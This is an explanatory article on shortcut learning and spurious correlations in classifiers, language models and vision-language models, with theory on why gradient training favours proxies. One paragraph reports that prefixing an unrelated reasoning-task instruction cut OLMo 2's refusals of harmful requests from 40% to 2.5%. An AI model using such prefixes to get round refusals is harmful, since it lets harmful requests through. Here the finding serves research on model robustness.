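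The models' mistakes on HANS more likely came from the shortage of counterexamples in MultiNLI than from awkward sentences or an inability to tell a subject from an object. The models generally did very well once McCoy and colleagues added pairs like those in HANS to the training data. The sentences are somewhat awkward, and ordinary people got only 76% of them right, but they did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so their mistakes had a different cause from the models'. Earlier work had also found that BERT did well on grammatical tests that require telling a subject from an object.

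### Finding cues automatically

McCoy and colleagues had to guess the cue before they could test for it. *UNMASK* automates both the guessing and the testing. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. On MultiNLI, this produced 625 candidates. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the pipeline kept those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the data and selected the top ten. These included word overlap, negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise.

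The next step tests whether a trained model uses each pattern. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, a second language model checks the result, and the pipeline measures how much the classifier's prediction moves. If *k* is the label that the pattern predicts, *x* the original text and *x′* the edited one, the measure is the average of

$$\Delta p = p_\theta(k \mid x') - p_\theta(k \mid x)$$

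A clearly negative average means the classifier was relying on the pattern, or on something the edit removed with it. Reducing the word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 percentage points. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. In sentiment classification, the statistical step flagged words like "terrible", much as it would flag webbed feet in Waterbirds, but the editing step showed no reliance on any of the 13 testable patterns.

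The edits don't always preserve the correct label, though 94 of 100 accepted edits did in one check. The pipeline usually removes patterns together when they occur in the same text, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. It also can't determine whether a pattern is irrelevant to the task. The largest effect in a dataset of toxic comments came from removing insults such as "idiot", which lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 points. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so this is a poor example of a proxy. The effect of racial and religious terms, 43 to 52 points in BERT, is much more worrying.

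*UNMASK* also compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but had much more pretraining. The extra pretraining helped a good deal with word order but not with the link between identity and toxicity. After ordinary training on MultiNLI, RoBERTa scored about 74% on HANS, while BERT scored about 52%, hardly better than always answering "entailment". On the toxic comments, worst-group accuracy was 55.7% for RoBERTa and 59.0% for BERT, with groups formed from the label and the identity that a comment mentions.

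### Do large language models still rely on proxies?

Current language models are much larger than BERT and RoBERTa and don't need a dataset like MultiNLI to learn the task, so its spurious cues affect them less. They could still have learned other proxies from their training text, but these are harder to study because that text is enormous and often secret.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models link a question's grammatical pattern to its subject. A trained model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to the nonsense sentence "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech. For a controlled test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open family of language models, on 21,606 examples of 17 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a work's genre. Each kind of fact had its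 own sentence pattern.

| Size of OLMo 2 | Fact in its usual pattern | Same pattern, key words replaced by antonyms | Fact in another kind's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion parameters | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion parameters | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Size made no clear difference. The researchers had deliberately used vague wording, such as "a fundamental association", so the pattern was the main clue to which fact should complete a sentence. A model that gave the wrong kind of fact after the pattern changed had arguably learned correctly from its data. The antonyms are better evidence that the models relied on the pattern, because a model that used the meaning should have changed its answers, and these models mostly did not.

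The evidence for existing models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 69% to 36% when Shaib and colleagues moved from familiar to unfamiliar templates and replaced words with synonyms. But they classed a template as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording and as unfamiliar if it had failed. A model will usually do worse on a reworded version of something it has already failed, whatever the reason for the failure. The researchers call the GPT-4o and Llama 4 results speculative because they could not confirm what those models were trained on. They also tested no reasoning models.

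They also found that OLMo 2 refused 40% of a set of harmful requests, but only 2.5% when an instruction from an unrelated reasoning task came first. They attribute the drop to the instruction's sentence structure. But an instruction with the same structure and different words lowered refusals only to 36%, so the words seem to have mattered much more than the structure.

In early 2026, a Mastodon user's question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away spread online. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said to walk. Distance is usually a good proxy for whether walking makes sense, but it fails here because the car has to be at the car wash. *BrainBench* (2026) found that models averaged only 40% accuracy on questions with unstated physical constraints like this one. Its explanation is that models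 have seen many texts in which people walk to nearby places. That is plausible, but it is inferred from the models' answers, not from a count of the training data.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) has the most careful measurements. It tested seven models with downloadable weights, so it could measure the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive". Four sizes of Qwen3 from 4 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-20B all preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Across three scenarios of this kind, these six models answered 9 of 108 prompts correctly, and the preference for walking did not shrink steadily with size. GPT-OSS-120B answered 16 of 18 prompts correctly.

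The same study varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is a sensible answer. A model that correctly applied the constraint would choose "drive" for the car wash at every distance. Instead, in all seven models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the preference for driving grew with distance in much the same way as for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only raised that preference at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B got the right answer at 100 metres because this increase was large enough, but its answer still depended on distance, which should have been irrelevant.

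In July, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quoted answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that still recommended walking. Developers have released stronger models since then, and many may answer this question correctly. A correct answer would now prove little, because the question is famous and may be in their training data. A better test would change the distance or use a new errand.

### Vision-language models

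Vision-language models answer questions about images in words. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for spurious correlations in such a model's mistakes, because these models are not trained on a single task, such as telling waterbirds from landbirds, and so have no small training set in which to count correlations. GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong on four existing benchmarks. The researchers then had it review these errors, and it attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. Human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

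The researchers then checked the cause with generated images. For each case, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 cases, each with one original image and ten generated images that contain the feature. The table gives results for seven of the 15 models tested, with a random sample of other questions from the same sources for comparison.

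| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

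All 15 models did worse than chance on the original images. For GPT-4o this is nearly inevitable, because the benchmark consists of its mistakes. The other models' low scores show that many of the same images mislead models from different companies. The scores do not show how often this happens in normal use. The 124 cases are about 0.2% of the questions the researchers started with, although their filters would also have missed cues that neither GPT-4o nor a reviewer recognised.

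Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original images from 16% to 42%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it to 25%. The warning lowered its score on ordinary questions by only two points.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could learn to resist cues they had not seen in training. They fine-tuned two models on generated images for most of the 124 cases and tested them on the rest. On the original images of the unseen cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 35.2% to 78.4% and Llama 3.2 11B from 41.6% to 80.0%. But on ordinary questions, Qwen fell from 81.2% to 67.2% and Llama from 73.4% to 56.8%. Adding ordinary questions to the training set recovered about half of these losses but reduced the gains.

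The researchers suggest that the models learned to look at the whole scene, and that their earlier performance on ordinary questions had depended on shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that the models partly learned to avoid obvious answers, since the most obvious answer was wrong in every fine-tuning example. That would help on unseen SpuriVerse cases and hurt on ordinary questions, which matches the results. Fine-tuning on the original images instead, with one per case, raised Qwen's accuracy on unseen cases only to 45.6% but didn't lower its accuracy on ordinary questions. Each test also had only about 25 unseen cases.

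Newer image networks seem to represent objects better. In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal features that two networks produced for the Waterbirds pictures. With features from the older network, ResNet-50, the classifiers identified the background with 81% accuracy and the bird with 85%. With features from DINOv2 (2023), they identified the background with about 65% accuracy and the bird with about 95%. A model built on features like DINOv2's would gain less from using the background, though the background is still partly recoverable.

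Work from 2026 indicates that vision-language models still rely on proxies. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models that report an object because its usual background is present, even when the object is missing or unclear. It also notes that most evaluations don't separate errors caused by the background from other errors of this kind. *CueClash* (2026) reports that frontier models use a different kind of proxy, judging three-dimensional relations largely by positions in the two-dimensional image. The most important cues may be ones that nobody has thought to test. *SPELUNKA* (2026) points out that existing methods for finding such cues generally need a defined task on which to measure errors, and that a general-purpose model has no single task.

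## Why does training favour the proxy over the truth?

Ordinary training lowers a model's average error, and a correct answer counts the same whether the model used the truth or a proxy. When both work on the training data, the details of the training procedure determine which one the model uses. Even a classifier with only two input features can learn to rely on the proxy when the truth is available in its input.

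### A two-feature example

Suppose one feature is the truth, which is +1 or −1 and always equals the label. The other is the proxy, which is +3 or −3 and has the same sign as the label on every training example. A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts the sign of the total:

$$\text{score} = w_1 \times \text{truth} + w_2 \times \text{proxy}$$

Many pairs of weights classify this training set perfectly. Developers usually train classifiers by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. An example's *margin* is its score multiplied by its label, so a positive margin means a right answer. Developers usually measure the error with log loss, which keeps falling as the margins grow. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, gradient descent on log loss moves its weights toward the *max-margin* solution. Apart from an overall scale,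 these are the smallest weights (by the sum of their squares) that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

Here every training example imposes the same condition, $w_1 + 3w_2 \ge 1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy it are (0.1, 0.3). The sum of their squares is 0.10, compared with 0.11 for using the proxy alone and 1 for using the truth alone. Training favours the proxy because its values are three times as large as the true feature's, so it needs a smaller weight to have the same effect on the score. On a divergent case with a true feature of 1 and a proxy of −3, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier gets the case wrong, although the true feature was right on every training example.

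Adding that one divergent case to the training set with its true label imposes the further condition $w_1 - 3w_2 \ge 1$. Summing the two conditions gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the smallest weights are (1, 0) and the model no longer uses the proxy.

Networks trained on Waterbirds use the background to predict the label, even though the bird in the picture determines the label and the dataset has 240 counterexamples. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) points out that this behaviour is puzzling and identifies two reasons for it, which it calls statistical skew and geometric skew.

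### Why counterexamples are often not enough

*Statistical skew* arises because gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution very slowly. Let *p* be the share of training examples on which the proxy agrees with the label. At the start, every example pulls on the weights about equally hard, so the weight on the proxy grows in proportion to 3(2*p* − 1) and the weight on the truth in proportion to 1. With *p* = 0.95, that is 2.7 to 1. The pulls then weaken as the classifier fits the examples, which leaves little force to undo the early mistake. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that after training time *t*, the proxy's contribution to the score, relative to the truth's, is of order

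$$\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{\ln t}$$

at most, and that it cannot shrink faster than 1/ln *t*. Halving it therefore means roughly squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In the two-feature task the classifier still gets the counterexamples right fairly soon, but it keeps some weight on the proxy and will fail if the proxy is larger in later data.

*Geometric skew* would persist even with unlimited training. In the two-feature task, the truth is a single clean number. In a real image it is spread over many pixels, and some birds are harder to recognise than others. Nagarajan and colleagues measured how large the weights of a max-margin classifier must be to separate handwritten digits, and found that they grow with the number of training examples. A classifier that uses only the truth must pay this cost for the whole training set. One that uses the proxy for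 the majority has to pay it only for the few exceptions. If the proxy is +1 or −1, its weight in the max-margin solution satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{proxy}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert} - 1$$

where $\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert$ is the size of the smallest weights that separate all the examples by the truth alone, and $\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert$ is the same quantity for the exceptions alone. If the exceptions need weights only a sixteenth as large, the proxy's weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the proxy then lowers an example's margin by at least 1, which is all the margin that training guaranteed.

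A classifier can also fit the exceptions without using the truth. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number, the truth, always equalled the label. Another, the proxy, was +10 or −10 and matched the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise. After training, the classifier was right on every training example. But on test data where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, and it was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training set.

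The noise made this possible because each example's 298 random numbers are effectively unique, so a classifier can correct its answer on one exception by adding a little weight in the direction of that exception's noise. With *d* noise features, the correction on the exception grows in proportion to *d*, while the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of *d*. The proxy is large enough to outweigh that disturbance. The corrections don't help with new exceptions, because their noise is different.

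### Memorisation in large networks

The classifier in that experiment memorised its exceptions despite having fewer weights than training examples, but larger models can do this more easily. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, counting each group equally in the training objective. The table gives the models' errors on the worst group.

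| Dataset | Best small model, training error | Best small model, test error | Models with no training error, test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 12.4% | 25.6% | Over 60% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 17.7% | 26.6% | At least 42.4% |

The large models fitted every blond man and every waterbird on land in the training set, but this did not carry over to new examples of either group. Their average test error was still lower than the small models'. This result applies to training that gives the groups equal weight. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size, presumably because a small model's average error can stay low even if it misclassifies a group that makes up 1% of that average. So memorisation explains why large models can fit the counterexamples perfectly and still rely on the proxy, but it is not the only reason models rely on it.

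Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose the proxy is wrong on 5% of the training examples, and the true features are noisy enough to be wrong on 20%. A model that relies on the proxy then has to memorise a quarter as many examples as one that relies on the true features. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the squared size of the weights grows with the number of exceptions to the proxy if the classifier uses the proxy, and with the size of the whole training set if it uses the true features.

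Their simulations support this account. They generated 3,000 examples in which the proxy matched the label 90% of the time and was much less noisy than the truth. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of the large models levelled off at about 55%. Increasing model size no longer did harm when the researchers replaced the proxy with noise or made the groups equal in size.

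### Simplicity bias

The proxies so far were larger or cleaner than the truth, but training can also favour a proxy because it is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. If all the positive examples have high values of a feature and all the negative ones have low values, one straight piece is enough. If the two classes alternate in five bands, the boundary needs four.

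In one experiment, networks trained on data with 50 features, each of which could perfectly predict the label alone. One feature separated the classes with a single cut, while the other 49 split them into five alternating bands. Shuffling the simple feature among the examples reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 others had no effect. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the five-band features, so those features were not too hard to learn.

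The same team then made images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. In one class, a zero appeared above a car, and in the other, a one appeared above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these by the digit and did not use the vehicle, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs. This experiment is less conclusive about simplicity, because digits also differ from photographs in contrast and variety. It also measures only the networks' answers, and a network may encode information that its answers do not reflect.

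In one experiment, the simple feature was right on only 95% of examples, while each of the more complex seven-band features was right on all of them. The networks still used the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they must have memorised many of the examples on which the simple feature failed, as the large models did on CelebA.

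*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) argues that more data should eventually overcome the preference for a simple proxy. It treats learning as describing the labels as briefly as possible, where the total length is that of the rule plus a list of corrections. A proxy that is wrong on 5% of examples needs about 0.29 bits of corrections per example, so a perfect rule that takes 1,000 more bits to describe becomes the shorter option after about 3,500 examples. With no counterexamples, the proxy needs no corrections, so no amount of data would favour the perfect rule. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts. Shah and colleagues' networks did not move, even with enough data to learn the complex features separately, so real networks probably follow the theory only roughly.

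### A proof for the XOR problem

Experiments like these show which feature a trained network uses, but not how it came to use it. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed the whole course of training mathematically for one task.

Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so no linear rule can compute it. The third number is the proxy, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases, called counterexamples. The remaining numbers are random. The network has one layer of hidden units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero and multiplies the result by an output weight. Every training step uses new examples, so the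 network can't succeed by memorising them.

Learning then goes through two phases.

1. **The proxy takes over.** In a very short opening stage, each unit's weight on the proxy takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. From then on the two reinforce each other, and the proxy weight grows exponentially. The weights for XOR also grow exponentially, but from a much smaller start, because a unit gets little push toward XOR until it already responds to the right combination of two inputs. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is simply the value of the proxy on nearly all inputs.
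2. **The truth stays suppressed.** This phase takes up most of the training. The network now has large margins on the examples where the proxy is right, so those examples hardly change the weights any more. They make up nearly all the data, and XOR needs their influence to grow.

In the second phase, the change in a unit's proxy weight at each step is, up to a constant factor,

$$\eta\, w_{\text{proxy}}\left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right)$$

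where η is the step size and $\bar\gamma$ is the average margin that the proxy produces. While $\bar\gamma$ is small, the bracket is close to ½ − λ and the proxy grows quickly. As $\bar\gamma$ increases, the bracket shrinks toward zero. The growth of the XOR weights shrinks too, exponentially in $\bar\gamma$.

The theorem covers extreme correlations, where λ falls toward zero faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer. After about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a proxy, its accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the proxy is right and 0% on the counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar do not rule out that the network could learn XOR with longer training.

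For a fixed share of counterexamples, the evidence comes mainly from simulations. The bracket in the formula reaches zero when $\bar\gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is about 2.2 if λ is 10%. If training pushes $\bar\gamma$ past that value, the proxy's weight starts to fall and XOR can grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, XOR stayed suppressed in a run with 10% counterexamples. With a large enough share, several units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the proxy.

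LaBonte and Muthukumar also proved that the truth eventually overtakes the proxy in an idealised version with a single unit, where reducing the counterexamples from 10% to 1% makes the truth grow about 4.3 times more slowly. No one has yet proved this for a whole network. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar mechanism, in which a network that has fully learned the proxy gets little further signal from the majority. The counterexamples then have relatively more influence and can push a capable model toward the truth. Both accounts hold only if the counterexamples keep that influence, which they would lose if the network memorised them.

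### Simplicity, size, frequency or the loss function?

Each of these four factors can make a model rely on a proxy, and experiments that change one at a time show that none is the only cause.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a clue's size affects how much a network relies on it. Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either shape predicted the label. The two clues were equally simple and, at first, equally reliable. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle as the researchers made it larger relative to the square. At a size ratio of four, the network favoured the circle even when the circle's colour was the less reliable clue. Similarly, on the more natural images from Waterbirds, networks recognised birds on the wrong background more accurately when the researchers enlarged the bird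 or removed patches or colour from the background.

Hermann and colleagues also found that linear models had almost no such bias, which seems to contradict the two-feature example. The difference is probably in the data. The classes in their data overlapped, so there was one best set of weights, and a linear model could reach it by giving the larger feature a proportionally smaller weight. In the two-feature example, many sets of weights classify the data perfectly, and the preference for small weights determines which one is learned. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer were biased even on the overlapping data, and deeper networks were more biased.

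Nagarajan and colleagues tested the effect of frequency alone. They made two copies of a set of images and added a proxy that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, because they add no new conditions for a max-margin classifier to satisfy. Even so, networks trained on the ten-to-one set performed worse when the proxy changed than networks trained without the duplicates.

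Size and frequency can also make up for each other. In a simplified network, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the condition under which the proxy starts out growing faster than the truth:

$$\beta_{\text{proxy}}\,(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_{\text{truth}}$$

Here β is the strength of a feature and α is the share of examples on which the proxy is right. In Waterbirds, where α is 95%, the proxy needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the truth for training to favour it. If α were 75%, it would need to be twice as strong.

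It is harder to settle whether simplicity or the loss function is responsible. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and can't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later. In their 300-number task, the proxy and the truth were equally simple, so simplicity can't explain why the network preferred the proxy. They attribute the preference to log loss, which keeps rewarding larger margins on the majority. But Shah and colleagues' results show that a tendency to maximise margins can't be the whole explanation, because a max-margin network would have combined the simple and complex features, and theirs used only the simple ones. They also proved that a network with one hidden layer does this even when the simple feature separates the classes by a much smaller distance than the complex ones.

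Puli and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss so that it stops rewarding large margins and pushes all examples toward the same margin. In the two-feature example with its counterexample, equal margins require $w_1 + 3w_2 = w_1 - 3w_2$, so the proxy's weight must be zero. Without the counterexample, the margins are equal whichever feature the classifier uses, so the change doesn't help. Four versions of the new loss gave the following worst-group accuracies on three standard datasets. In one of these, CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the proxy is a mention of a demographic group.

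| Dataset | Log loss | Four losses that equalise margins |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9% to 80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4% to 82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8% to 69.9% |

All four versions helped on all three datasets, so the loss function is part of the cause. The best version recovered only about 10 of the 29 points missing on Waterbirds, so the loss function is not the whole cause, though mislabelled images account for some of the remaining gap. The figures are averages of just two runs, and for log loss on CelebA the standard deviation was 9.4 points, nearly as large as the improvement.

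Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a reason why changing the loss is not enough. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small, on data that form clusters. If the centres of the clusters are at right angles to each other, the weight that the network gives to the direction of a cluster has the size

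$$\frac{\pi m}{\sigma^2 + \pi m^2}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* the distance of its centre from zero and σ² the average variance within clusters. With no variance, the weight is 1/*m* and frequency makes no difference. With *m* = 1 and σ² = 1, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets 13 times the weight of one with 2.5%. Adding a strong penalty on large margins to log loss leads to the same solution as squared error, so it leaves this preference in place.

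These results are compatible with Puli and colleagues' proof because the two papers make different assumptions about the truth. In the 300-number task, the truth is one exact number, and a classifier can give every example the same margin by using it alone. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every feature is noisy, so no classifier can do that. When the truth is noisy, the proxy also carries real information about the labels. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, in linear regression, relying on a proxy can lower the error on new data from the same source.

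## Does a model that relies on the proxy also learn the truth?

A network that classifies birds by their background may have learned nothing about birds, or it may have learned to recognise them but given the background more weight. Accuracy on pictures where the bird and background don't match can't tell these apart, because both networks would get the same pictures wrong. Fixing the first network would require teaching it about birds with new pictures, while the second would only need to combine its existing features differently.

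### Waterbirds without the background

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this by training a ResNet-50 on each of four versions of Waterbirds. They measured worst-group accuracy on the normal test pictures and on the same pictures with the background replaced by plain grey.

| Training pictures | Normal test pictures | Birds on grey |
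|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches the bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any counterexamples got most of its worst group wrong, but with the background removed it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. So it could recognise the birds, but the background was overriding that information. The last row is a reason for some caution, because that network never saw a background in training and so can't have learned the correlation. It also did much worse on normal pictures, so unfamiliar scenery evidently causes errors too.

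The researchers also found that the network's score for a whole picture was close to the sum of its scores for the two parts:

$$\text{score}(\text{bird on background}) \approx \text{score}(\text{bird}) + \text{score}(\text{background})$$

The model therefore misclassifies a waterbird in a forest when the forest contributes more than the bird. The same thing happens with the roles reversed. When the task was to identify the background and the bird was a perfect proxy for it, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on normal pictures and 92.7% on pictures with the birds removed.

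### How much came from pretraining

All these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, so they may have learned about birds there. One way to check is to train a *linear probe*, a simple linear classifier, on a network's internal activations to see what they encode. Kirichenko and colleagues trained probes to predict the true label from the activations just before the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. The table gives the probes' worst-group accuracy.

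| How the network was trained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The biased dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the biased dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |

On Waterbirds, most of the network's ability to recognise birds came from training on ImageNet. A network trained only on the 4,795 Waterbirds pictures encoded so little about the birds that a probe did hardly better than guessing. On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training pictures, the network learned to recognise blond hair mostly from the biased data.

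Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found an even clearer case in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. A larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet whose categories include many of the Waterbirds species, reached 94% before training on any Waterbirds pictures and 94.3% afterwards. They warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns good features. The 94% in the first table therefore shows mainly that biased training left existing bird features intact, and is weak evidence that a network can learn such features from biased data.

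### The Dominoes images

A better test starts from a network with random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues used two-part images called *Dominoes*, which resemble the stacked digits and vehicles of Shah and colleagues. The proxy is the top half, which is always a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determines the label and shows a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

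When the halves matched in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0% for all three pairings. The researchers used probes to test whether the network had also learned the bottom half. Blacking out the top half would not have been a fair test, because a black square resembles a 1 more than a 0 and the network might still be relying on the top half. With a correlation of 95% or 99%, the probes identified the bottom half almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone. With a perfect correlation, they still did well on the digits and the clothes, but not on the vehicles.

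A successful probe doesn't prove that the network learned the truth, since features learned for one task can happen to be useful for another. To check for this, the researchers trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted probes for the bottom half. These probes reached 92.5% on 7s and 9s, 92.1% on clothes and 61.4% on vehicles. Probes on the networks trained on whole images with a perfect correlation reached 99% on 7s and 9s, but did no better than this baseline on clothes and vehicles. So only the digit pairing gives clear evidence that a network learned the truth when its training data had no counterexamples to make the truth useful.

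In a similar experiment, the information declined as counterexamples became rarer. A network sorted handwritten digits into five classes, each of which usually had its own colour. Without this correlation, the network's worst-group accuracy was 94.5%.

| Share of training digits in their class's usual colour | Network's own answers | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
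| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The network's answers got worse much faster than the information in its activations did. At 99.5%, the network failed completely on at least one group, but a probe could still recover the digit class at least 80% of the time.

### When networks suppress the truth

The probe results don't contradict those of Shah and colleagues, whose image experiment used a perfect correlation and measured only the networks' answers.

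Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, examined activations and found that some predictive features were partly lost. They trained networks on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. After training, one of the two was always much easier to decode. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order a probe found in an untrained network. In some layers, the property that was harder to decode had become harder to decode than before training, so training had removed information that the random weights had preserved. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports some signs of the same kind of information loss in a network trained on digits paired with CIFAR photographs.

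In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave small networks lists of 32 binary numbers. Half of each list contained a feature that a linear rule could read, and the other half contained one that required an XOR-type rule. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy one even when it matched only 80%. Linear probes could reliably decode the difficult feature only when the networks were using it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

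Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the truth remains decodable if the correlation is below 100% or if the truth is not too much more complex than the proxy. The binary task is an exception to the first condition, because the easy feature was often wrong there. But those networks had only 256 training examples, which may have been too few to learn a difficult rule when an easy one was available. A network is most likely to represent the truth if it learned it in earlier training or has enough counterexamples to learn it from. It is least likely to do so if it starts from random weights, the proxy is perfect and the truth is much harder to extract.

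### Deep feature reweighting

If a network already encodes the truth, a probe for the truth can replace its last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues call this *deep feature reweighting*.

1. Train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest. The frozen part turns each input $x$ into a list of activations $e(x)$, which has 2,048 numbers for a ResNet-50.
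3. Take a small set of examples with true labels, preferably ones the network has not trained on. Keep everything from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer to the activations of these examples. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples and average the resulting weights.

With labels $y_j$ of +1 or −1, the new layer has the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

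$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\left(1+e^{-y_j(w\cdot e(x_j)+b)}\right)+\lambda\sum_k |w_k|$$

The first part is the log loss on the *m* balanced examples. The second part penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This penalty is useful because the layer has far more weights than examples. In the Waterbirds validation set, the smallest groups have 133 pictures, so a balanced sample of all four groups has 532. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

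| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
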